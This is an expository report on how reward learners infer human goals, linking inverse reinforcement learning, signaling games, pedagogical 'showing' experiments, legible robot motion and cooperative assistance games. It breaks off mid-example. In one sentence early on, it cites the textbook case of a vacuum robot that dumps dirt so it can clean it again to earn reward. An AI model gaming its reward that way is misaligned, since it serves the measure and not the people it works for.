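# Deliberate signals in human behavior and how reward learners interpret them

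## Inferring goals from behavior, and what a signaling game is

A reward learner is a machine that infers what a person wants from what the person does, and then acts on that inference. A route planner that learns drivers' preferences from their trips is one example, and a delivery robot that follows its owner around a park to learn which paths to use would be another. People often know that such a machine is learning from them, and they may change what they do to make their wishes plainer or to steer the machine toward a result they like. An action chosen partly for what a machine will infer from it is a kind of message. Economists and biologists have had a theory of such messages, called signaling theory, since the 1970s. It deals with when an observer can learn something from an action that someone took with the observer in mind.

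Studying how reward learners interpret deliberate signals requires a model from machine learning of how a machine infers goals from behavior, and the signaling game from economics. The two fit together closely, though not perfectly.

### From behavior to goals

A reward function scores each course of action by how well it serves what somebody wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and the machine searches by trial and error for behavior that scores well. Writing one is easy enough for chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an example from the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). It is much harder for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Even a reward function that looks sensible can reward the wrong behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan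 and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming that the behavior is at least roughly optimal for that function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for doing this. The learner then uses the reward function to act on the person's behalf. For example, a robot that sees its owner go to the coffee machine every morning should conclude that the owner wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it should not start wanting coffee itself.

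IRL is attractive partly because it has many potential sources of data. In an essay on how IRL can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans observe that any record of human behavior could be one, but they expect books and videos to be very hard to use because the learner would first have to work out what actions the people in them are taking. Records of trips are easier to use. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

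An observer can rarely identify an agent's goal from its behavior alone. A reward function that scores everything zero makes any behavior optimal, and many less trivial reward functions usually fit too. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates, preferring the reward function that best distinguishes the observed behavior from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), thought it a mistake to insist on one answer. They give a four-state example in which high reward at any of three different states would explain the agent's behavior. Their learner assigns a probability to every candidate reward function and updates the probabilities as it observes actions.

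### Noisily rational choice

To revise them, the learner needs to know how probable each action is under each goal. Assuming perfect rationality would be risky, since a single slip by the person would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice because the formula comes from statistical physics:

P(action | goal) = exp(value of the action / τ) ÷ sum of exp(value / τ) over all available actions

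The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and acting well from then on. The temperature τ sets how random the person's choices are. At τ = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely; at τ = 0.5, it is about 7.4 times as likely. As τ approaches zero, the person always takes the best action, and as τ grows large, the choice becomes random. Many papers write β for 1/τ and call it the person's degree of rationality.

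Several arguments lead to this formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Another derivation, described in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starts from an agent with limited energy to spend on finding out which actions are good. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always pick the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Under one standard assumption about those hidden reasons, their choices appear to the observer to follow the same formula. None of this establishes that people actually choose this way. Ramachandran and Amir defend the formula modestly, on the grounds that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with.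 *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model.

With the choice rule in hand, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the learner gave the goal before it saw anything. For a series of actions, the learner multiplies their probabilities together. To justify the multiplication, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect reward, not experimenting, and that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time, whatever has happened so far. The second assumption excludes anyone who monitors how much the learner has understood and adjusts their behavior accordingly.

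Jeon and colleagues show that the same method applies to much more than demonstrations, the courses of action from which a learner draws its conclusions. For example, someone who presses a robot's off switch could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that the person considered stopping better than whatever it was about to do.

### The grass example

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a small example in which a robot watches a person cross a park. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always acceptable, and it starts out giving probability 1/2 to the grass being fine to walk on and 1/2 to it being forbidden. The walker is literal, meaning that she acts only to achieve her own goal and ignores what the robot will infer. If she thinks the grass is fine, both routes suit her equally and she takes each half the time. If she thinks it is forbidden, she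 takes the pavement.

Now the robot sees her on the pavement. Suppose it is a literal learner, one that assumes the person is literal. The chance that grass is fine and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance that grass is forbidden and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The probability that grass is fine, given that she took the pavement, is therefore 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. If she had crossed the grass, the robot would have been certain that grass is fine. Taking the pavement is weaker evidence. Each further walk on the pavement halves the odds that grass is fine, so after five walks in total the robot still gives "fine" a probability of 1/33, or about 3 percent.

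These figures assume that nobody steps on forbidden grass by mistake. If walkers are noisy, with a cost of 2 units for stepping on forbidden grass and a temperature of 1, a walker who thinks the grass is forbidden still steps on it about 12 percent of the time. Seeing the walker on pavement then puts the probability of "fine" at 0.36, almost the same as without noise, but seeing the walker on grass raises it only to 0.81.

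The answer also depends on which options the robot thinks the walker had. Suppose pavement runs along both sides of the lawn and the robot counts left and right as separate routes. A literal walker who thinks the grass fine now has three equally good options and ends up on pavement two times in three. The robot's probability for "fine" after seeing pavement rises from 1/3 to 2/5, even though the walker's wishes haven't changed. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this sort of difficulty in 1960. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Strictly speaking, the choice rule causes the problem by obeying that principle, because it keeps the odds between grass and the left-hand pavement even however many copies of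 the pavement the robot adds. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, since in a demonstration the learner has to guess the set of options and may guess wrong.

A learner can make a similar mistake about what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes the walker knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. And if the woman in the park is not literal, 1/3 is the wrong number.

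### Signaling games

In a signaling game, one player, the sender, knows something that the other player, the receiver, would like to know. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, illustrate this with the sale of a used car. The car is either good or a lemon, and only the owner knows which. Game theorists call this private fact the sender's type, and the receiver starts with a prior over the possible types. The owner cannot prove that the car is good but can offer a warranty. The signal is the length of the warranty, from zero to four months. Buyers see it, revise their beliefs about the car, and respond with a price. Each side's payoff can depend on the type, the signal and the response, so the owner has to consider how buyers will interpret the warranty before choosing one.

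Buyers in turn have to think about which owners would offer which warranty, and the reasoning could go round forever. The usual way to stop it is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs that nobody has reason to abandon. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, state the two conditions for a finite game:

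- Sequential rationality: every type of sender uses only signals that are best for it, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver's response to every signal is best given the receiver's belief.
- Consistency: after any signal that some type actually sends, the receiver's belief follows from Bayes' rule and the sender's strategy. After a signal that nobody sends, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and the definition allows any belief.

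The park becomes a signaling game once the robot acts on its belief. Suppose it must carry a parcel across the same park for the walker. Cutting across the grass saves time worth 1 unit to her if grass is fine, but does 2 units of damage if it is forbidden. Taking the pavement is worth 0. Her own steps on forbidden grass also do 2 units of damage. She and the robot both want the highest total, so the robot should cut across only if it thinks the probability that grass is fine is above 2/3.

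An equilibrium is separating if each type sends a signal that no other type sends, so that the signal reveals the type. Here, everyone who thinks the grass is fine to walk on could cross it, while everyone who thinks it is forbidden could keep to the pavement. If the robot then sees someone take the pavement, the probability of "fine" falls to 0 instead of 1/3, and the robot stays off the grass. If it sees someone walk on the grass, it cuts across too. Nobody gains by switching, because a walker who thinks the grass is fine would lose time by taking the pavement, and one who thinks it is forbidden would damage the grass by crossing it and lead the robot to do the same.

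In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal. Suppose all walkers keep to the pavement, whatever they think of the grass. The robot learns nothing from this, so its belief stays at 1/2 and it takes the pavement too. For this pattern to be an equilibrium, the robot must also have some belief about a walker who steps on the grass, even though none does. If it would treat such a step as a slip and keep its belief at 1/2, a walker who thinks the grass is fine gains nothing by stepping on it, and the pattern meets both conditions.

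That belief is strange, because a walker who thought the grass was forbidden could only lose by stepping on it. Game theorists have proposed tests to rule out equilibria that rest on beliefs like this. In the simplest test that Kreps and Sobel present, the intuitive criterion, the receiver rules out any type that would do worse by sending the unexpected signal, however the receiver interpreted it. In the park, this leaves only walkers who think the grass is fine to walk on, so the robot should cut across after seeing someone on the grass. Walkers who think the grass is fine would then rather use it, so the pooling pattern fails the test.

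Partial pooling falls between separating and pooling, since a signal narrows the type down to a group without identifying it. Many authors, including Sahitaj and colleagues, call this semi-separating. In the park example, a third possibility is that the lawn has fresh seed on it and is off limits for this week only. Walkers who think the grass is fine to walk on cross it, and everyone else takes the pavement. A robot that sees someone take the pavement can infer that it should stay off the grass today, but not whether it may use the grass next week. No equilibrium could separate all three goals, because there are only two routes.

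Kreps and Sobel also allow a type to randomize between a signal only it sends and one it shares with other types. The literal walker does this when she thinks the grass is fine, but her habit is not an equilibrium of the parcel game. The robot cuts across if she takes the grass, but if she takes the pavement its belief falls to 1/3 and it goes the long way round. The two routes are equally good for her own walk, but the robot's response makes the grass better overall, so she has a reason to stop tossing a coin.

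Two parties who adjust to each other over time may not end up in a separating pattern. Sahitaj and colleagues simulated several standard learning algorithms and found that they reliably settled on strict equilibria, in which every player would do worse by switching, but mostly failed to settle when the only equilibrium required randomizing. In the park example, the separating pattern is strict and the pooling one is not, which is mildly encouraging, though algorithms in small artificial games may not be much of a guide to people.

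### Where the vocabularies meet

| Signaling game | Reward learning | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Person | Walker |
| Receiver | Learner | Robot |
| Type | Goal, or reward function | Grass is fine or forbidden |
| Signal | Demonstration | Grass or pavement |
| Sender's strategy | Model of how the person chooses | Half and half if fine, pavement if forbidden |
| Belief after the signal | Posterior over reward functions | 1/3 for "fine" after pavement |
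| Response | What the learner then does | Robot's own route |

Signaling games and IRL use the same Bayesian arithmetic but differ in how the sender's strategy is set. In a signaling game, the sender chooses it based on how the receiver will respond, whereas in IRL the designer fixes it in advance, usually as noisily rational choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that classic IRL is the learner's best response to a person who acts "as if no robot exists".

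In 1981, Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished keyhole from intended recognition in work on plan recognition, the related problem of inferring an agent's plan from its actions. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) explains that in keyhole recognition the observer watches an agent go about its normal business, while in intended recognition the agent cooperates and acts so that the observer will understand. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) also lists obstructed recognition, where the agent knows about the observer and deliberately interferes. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports that the vast majority of methods are for the keyhole case.

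IRL generally treats behavior as evidence from a person who doesn't know that anyone is interpreting it, even when that person has set out to teach. This assumption is probably fair for the drivers in Google's trip data, but it is odd for a person who has agreed to give a robot a demonstration and almost certainly knows that the robot is learning from it. Jeon and colleagues note that people communicate some information about their goals on purpose and reveal the rest unintentionally, but their choice rule treats an action the same way in either case. What should the robot conclude from the walker's use of the pavement if she has noticed the robot behind her and chosen her route with that in mind?

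## When an action becomes a signal: showing compared with doing

The robot can learn about the walker's goal from her route whether or not she has noticed the robot. If she hasn't, the route is a cue, because it informs the robot only as a by-product of her walk. If she chose the route because of what the robot would conclude from it, the route is a signal. A wolf that singles out a limping deer is using a cue, since the deer isn't limping to inform the wolf.

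Philosophers and biologists draw this line in different places. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice separated natural from non-natural meaning. Certain spots naturally mean measles, though nobody put them there to inform the doctor. Words have non-natural meaning, and so do some gestures. Grice denied that a gesture has non-natural meaning simply because it tends to produce some attitude in an audience. According to the lecture notes *Grice on Meaning*, his final account requires the speaker to have three intentions: that the audience believe something, that it recognize this intention, and that this recognition produce the belief. A walker who keeps to the pavement to influence what the robot believes, while hoping it will think she hasn't seen it, has only the first intention.

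Biologists need a definition that also covers creatures without intentions. John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003) define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved.

Neither definition quite suits reward learning. Grice's excludes a person who picks an informative route without caring whether the learner realizes why, and the biologists' concerns evolution, which has had no time to shape communication between people and robots. In this report, a signal is an action chosen because it will inform. This definition keeps Grice's first intention and drops the other two. A simple test is whether the person would have done the same with nobody watching.

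The test works well enough for an exaggerated reach. Someone reaching for the left of two mugs swings her hand wide to the left. The swing is a signal if she does it so that the robot can tell early which mug she wants, and a cue if she does it to avoid knocking over the other mug. She may well have both reasons, in which case the swing is a signal to some degree.

A habit learned from being watched is harder to classify. Suppose a robot once misjudged where its owner keeps her mugs, so she began setting them down slowly in plain view. A year later she does it without thinking, even when the robot is charging in another room. She no longer intends to inform anyone, but the habit exists only because of its effect on the robot. Oxford University Press' textbook summary, *Chapter 10 Summary*, describes a similar process in evolution called ritualization, in which a trait that already provides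 cues can become a signal if the sender benefits from how receivers respond. It seems best to count the owner's habit as a signal because of its history. A learner that took it for ordinary behavior might conclude that she likes to move slowly.

The opposite mistake is to treat a detour taken for its own sake as a message. If a walker goes around by the pond because she likes the ducks, her detour is still a cue, even if she knows that a robot is behind her. A learner that made this mistake might infer that she was warning it to stay off the lawn.

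In all three cases, what the action means depends on why the person acted, but the learner observes only the action. It therefore needs a model of how people behave when they are trying to inform, and how that differs from what they would do anyway.

### A model of showing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) offers such an account, and opens with the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner handles the raw meat efficiently and safely, but when she is teaching a beginner, she makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands afterwards.

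The model has three layers. In the first, doing, a literal person picks each step by the noisily rational choice rule, so the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In the second, an observer interprets the path as a literal learner would, starting with all goals equally likely. P_observing(goal | path) is the probability this observer assigns to a goal after seeing the path.

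In the third layer, the person who is showing picks paths according to how strongly they would convince that observer of the true goal:

P_showing(path | goal) = P_observing(goal | path)^α ÷ sum of P_observing(goal | path′)^α over all paths

The exponent α sets how strongly the person favors convincing paths. At α = 0, she picks a path uniformly at random. At α = 1, she picks each path with probability proportional to the belief it would produce, and as α grows, she increasingly picks the most convincing path.

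In the park example, the literal observer gave "fine" a probability of 1 after seeing the walker take the grass and 1/3 after seeing her take the pavement. A walker who knows that the grass is fine and wants to show it, with α = 1, therefore takes the grass with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. With α = 2, that probability rises to 9/10. If she were only doing, and not trying to show anything, it would be 1/2.

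Ho and colleagues took the third layer from psychologists' models of how people teach concepts by example. Good examples have to fit the concept and rule out its rivals. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples, and could give either 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. If she drew even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, the two sequences would be equally likely. But a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". Say the numbers run from 1 to 202, so 101 of them are even, and the learner considers only these two concepts and starts out thinking them equally likely. Under "even numbers", each sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Under "the number 2", the first is certain and the second is impossible. So a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in a million, while one who sees 2, 18,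 202 is sure of it.

### Why showing leads to detours and loops

The same reasoning, applied to movement, favors paths that would make little sense for any other goal. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small grid, three squares wide and two high, with two goals. If the start is in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right, a person can reach X in two steps by going up and then left, or left and then up. Both routes are equally good for someone who only wants to reach X.

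Going up first is also a sensible way to start toward Y, while going left is a mistake for someone heading there. Suppose walkers make a wrong move one time in ten and otherwise split evenly between equally good moves. Someone heading for X takes each of the two routes with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Someone heading for Y would reach X by mistake along the upper route with probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, and along the left-hand route with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The observer's belief in X is then 0.90 after the upper route and 0.98 after the left-hand one. The showing formula therefore gives the left-hand route a higher probability, though only slightly at α = 1. At α = 10, the left-hand route is more than twice as likely as the upper one.

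Loops come from the multiplication in the first layer. Suppose an orange tile may be safe or dangerous, and a literal person is four times as likely to step onto it if it is safe. A literal observer treats each visit as a fresh choice, so one visit makes the odds 4 to 1 that orange is safe, a second makes them 16 to 1, and a third 64 to 1. Looping works only if the return to the starting point doesn't undo the message. In the two-goal grid, stepping left and then coming back would undo it, because the return is a wrong move for X and a good one for Y. But stepping off an orange tile onto a neutral one gives little evidence about orange either way.

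### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 60 participants (one excluded for missing data) moved around a grid with three possible goals. Every participant learned from the instructions which goal held the reward. Those in the Do condition expected a bonus for each correct goal they reached. Those in the Show condition read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X" and expected a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

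Each participant had three trials with each goal. For two of the goals, the model favors one route over another. If the goal is in the upper right, for example, going right first could equally mean that the person wants the goal in the lower right, so going up first is clearer. Participants in the Show condition took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials (61 percent), compared with 1.05 (35 percent) in the Do condition. This difference appeared even though reaching the goal already revealed its location.

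For the third goal, in the lower right corner, the model predicts no difference between showing and doing. But people who were showing swerved toward it, changing direction more than once, on an average of 0.83 out of 3 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were doing. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve signals an intention to head "directly" for the corner, presumably by zigzagging along the diagonal. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but it implies that people have ways of being clear that the model doesn't capture.

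The second experiment gave people more to teach. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. After practicing on all eight, 58 participants with usable data played a round with each, knowing which colors were safe. Participants in the Show condition also learned that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus. The different grid matters because a partner on the same grid could copy the path.

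People who were doing took efficient routes, while those who were showing wandered through several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones, and retraced their steps. People who were showing revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing. Greater randomness would not explain this, since the showing model fit their behavior better than a model of doing with more noise.

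The researchers then gave the recorded paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the reward function under which an observed path is most probable. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, both with people's paths and with paths the two models generated. Showing helped even though the algorithm treats every path as doing and searches a continuous range of rewards, whereas the showing model assumes an observer choosing among eight.

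Two features of the design limit how far these results generalize. The Show instructions asked people to communicate, which is more than letting them know that someone is watching. And in the second experiment, people gave up almost nothing by being clear. They lost no points for visiting safe tiles, extra steps took only time, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people will give up to be understood.

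### Planning to change a belief

The showing formula has trouble with that question because it contains no term for the person's own reward. In the park example, the noisy walkers step on forbidden grass about 12 percent of the time when they are just walking. Under the showing formula with α = 1, the same walkers step on it about 23 percent of the time when they want to show that it is forbidden. The damage to the grass affects their choice only through what the observer would infer from it.

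Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the formula with a planning problem. At each step, the person who is showing earns

task reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the true goal − observer's old belief)

The observer is still the literal one and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every move. The person plans ahead using both her position on the grid and the observer's current beliefs. The weight κ measures how much she cares about being understood, and at κ = 0 she only does the task. At κ = 3, a person who wants to show that the grass is forbidden steps on it about 3 percent of the time, which is much more sensible than 23 percent.

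The new rule also limits how much a walker will lose by taking a detour. If she knows the grass is fine, crossing it moves the observer's belief from 1/2 to 1, while taking the pavement lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3. These two outcomes differ by 2/3, so with κ = 3 she will accept a loss of up to 2 units to cross the grass. The rule also brings loops to an end, because each repeat visit changes the observer's belief less. Starting from even odds, the three visits to the orange tile raise the belief by 0.30, then 0.14, then 0.04, and soon another visit adds too little to justify the extra steps. In the 2016 formula, looping stops only because of limits on which paths are considered.

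Ho and colleagues give further reasons for the change. The first model required a list of every possible path in advance, and the fits to the tile data included only paths of at most 11 steps, although some participants took more than 25. It also could not handle environments where the same move can have different results. The new model gives a rule for what a person who is showing will do at each point, and an observer can use that rule to interpret her actions.

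In a reanalysis of the tile data, planning over the observer's beliefs explained behavior better than plain task planning for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show condition, and for one of the eight in the Do condition. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) fitted the model to each participant separately and found an average weight on the observer's beliefs of 5.31 for showing and 2.55 for doing. The weights are in the same units as the game's points. An observer with eight possibilities starts by giving the true one a probability of 1/8, so the average person who was showing valued bringing the observer to certainty at about 4.6 points, or a little more than two steps on dangerous tiles. In the Do condition, where participants had nobody to inform, the fuller model did not fit significantly better than task planning alone, so the 2.55 is weak evidence that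 they valued informing an observer.

In a second experiment in *Communication in Action*, participants had to give up points to be clear. Eighty participants crossed grids, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this 75% of the time, and weak jumpers 25%. Participants in the Show condition had to convey to a partner which kind they had, and would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

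A player can convey their jumping ability by jumping repeatedly and letting the partner count the results. A bolder option is to try to leap over a red tile, which makes sense only if the player expects to succeed. A partner who considers what the player is attempting can learn from the leap even if it fails. According to the model, a player who expected the partner only to count outcomes would have no reason to take the risk. People who were showing jumped more than people who were doing, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. They apparently risked points because they expected the partner to infer their intentions. The evidence is slightly less clear than in the tile task because the belief-planning model also fit the Do condition better than task planning did, though with a much smaller weight.

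The model takes κ as given and does not explain why anyone would care what the observer believes. In these experiments, the motive was the bonus. In an assistance game, where the person and the learner share one payoff, the person cares because the learner will later act on its beliefs.

### Does it help to know that someone is showing?

A pragmatic learner, which assumes the person is showing, adds a fourth layer that works backwards from the third. In the park at α = 1, the walker takes the pavement only 1/4 of the time if she wants to show that grass is fine, and always if she wants to show that it is forbidden. A robot that knows she is showing and sees her on the pavement should therefore lower its probability for "fine" to 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 1/5. This is lower than the literal learner's 1/3 because the robot takes into account that she would have had a reason to cross the grass if she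 wanted to show that it was fine.

To test whether people reason this way, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded tile paths to new participants, who judged whether each color was safe. They told half of these observers that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" the safe and dangerous colors, and told the rest nothing about the partner's intentions. Each path from the Do and Show conditions went to observers of both kinds.

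Observers' accuracy depended more on how the path was made than on what they were told about it. Paths from the Show condition raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.5, while the message about the partner's intentions raised them by a factor of 1.14. If 75 percent of judgments had otherwise been right, those factors would raise the figure to about 82 and 77 percent, respectively. Both effects were statistically significant, the second only barely. There was no sign that the message helped more with Show paths, so it may simply have made observers pay closer attention. In the jumper task, the message had no effect on accuracy. Ho and colleagues think this may be because observers there had only two possibilities to tell apart, and because the difference between the two kinds of path left little for interpretation to add.

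Studies of children give a stronger result. In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), described by Ho and colleagues, an unfamiliar block touched some paperclips while an adult was tidying up, and the paperclips stuck to it. Some children saw the adult drop the block and say "Oops!", some saw the adult place it there without comment, and some heard "Look, watch this" first. All the children then got blocks and paperclips that did not stick together. Four-year-olds who had heard the invitation explored the blocks longer and tried harder to pick up paperclips than the other two groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. The pragmatic model reproduces the four-year-olds' behavior, since a deliberate display is better evidence that the block is magnetic than an incidental contact. But Ho and colleagues already knew the result when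 they fitted the model, so the match supports the model less than a successful prediction would have.

A learner is not always told when a person is showing. *Communication in Action* therefore also includes a simulated observer that is unsure whether the person is showing and infers this from the path, along with everything else it infers. The observer gave people in the Show condition a higher probability of trying to inform than people in the Do condition, by 0.09 in the tile task and 0.17 in the jumper task. In these data, behavior reveals only a little about whether it is meant as a message.

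### Legible robots

Roboticists had already worked out much of this with the roles reversed, where the robot moves and the person infers its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that two properties of good motion can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If two bottles stand side by side, a hand reaching for the one on the right is most predictable if it goes straight there, and more legible if it first bends out to the right. The paper compares this to handwriting, since people write more clearly for others than in their own diaries.

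The mathematics of legible robot motion resembles that of the showing model. The observer reasons like a literal learner, and the robot looks for a path that convinces the observer of its true goal. The usual legibility score, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates, averages the observer's belief in that goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. The 2016 model of showing counts only the belief at the end of the path. When reaching the goal will reveal it a few steps later anyway, a score that rewards early clarity gives the robot a better reason to take a disambiguating path.

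Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the idea with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human. Those who judged legibility stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, where random guessing would earn 2.5, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a real but small difference. HERB's predictable path did not match people's expectations any better than its legible one. Five more people were asked how they thought HERB would reach, and they gave five different answers. Two of them expected it to come in from the side, one because its hand looked big enough to knock over the other object and one because a robot would be more careful than a human, so an exaggerated reach would have looked to them like ordinary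 caution.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the robot's path depart more and more from the efficient one. People recognized the goal sooner at first, but beyond a certain point more exaggeration didn't help. In a follow-up, people who saw the first half of the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than people who saw the first half of a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. A learner with a fixed list of goals can't conclude that the real goal isn't on the list, so it may draw a confident wrong conclusion from an overdone demonstration that would have puzzled a human observer.

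Later work has mostly looked for better ways to generate legible motion. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) traces the move from hand-built cost functions to reinforcement learning and then to diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. It criticizes an earlier diffusion method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is, since a robot with only one object in reach doesn't need to exaggerate its movement. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification when motion alone can't make clear what the robot or the person is about to do.

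When a person corrects a robot as it moves, each can signal to the other. The person can hardly show the robot what it has misunderstood unless they can tell what it is trying to do. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that legible motion can draw more informative feedback from people, but its finer effects on that feedback remain largely unexplored.

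## Why a person who shares the learner's goal gives up reward to inform it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The parcel game in the park was a small example. An assistance game needs no weight like κ for how much the person cares about being understood, because the learner's mistaken beliefs matter only through how they affect its actions.

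### The assistance game

The definition has six parts:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, written θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- a prior over starting states and goals, which both players know
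- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees the goal. At each step, the person and the robot observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and earn the same reward. They can also take turns, in which case the waiting player's action has no effect. The robot can base its choices on all the states and actions so far, but not on the reward, because the reward might reveal the goal.

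The reward contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The person still has a reason to teach, because a better-informed robot will earn more of the reward she cares about, and the robot has a reason to learn because it shares her reward. In an earlier model of assistance, by Fern and colleagues, a robot also helped someone whose goal it couldn't see. But that model treated the person as part of the environment, so she could not plan around the robot's inferences and had no incentive to teach.

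### What the learner has to remember

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard. Each may have seen things the other hasn't, so each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In an assistance game, the only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent.

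A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible goal. In the park, the rule might be "grass if it's fine, pavement if it's forbidden". The person takes the action listed for her goal. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that must act without seeing the whole state. For any pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same expected reward.

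An agent in a POMDP needs only its current belief to act optimally. The coordinator and the robot have made the same observations, so they hold the same belief about the goal. There is therefore an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot chooses actions using only the current state and its belief, and the person uses those and her goal. She can work out the robot's belief because she knows the prior and has seen all the evidence.

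An action's effect on that belief depends on the person's whole decision rule, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. This is why a walk on the pavement lowered the probability of "fine" to 1/3 under the literal walker's rule and to 0 in the separating equilibrium.

A person with four possible actions and six possible goals could follow any of 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, and the coordinator can combine each rule with any robot action. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid searching through all these rules. Given a candidate plan for the robot, their method calculates the best reply for a person with each goal and discards the other rules. In a simulated cooking task with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this cut the planning time from 395 seconds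 to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

### Paperclips and staples

Teaching is only interesting as a signal if the person will give up reward to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that a person sometimes will. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the full derivation.

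A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The person moves first and makes two paperclips (2, 0), one of each (1, 1) or two staples (0, 2). The robot sees her choice and then makes (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90), and the game ends.

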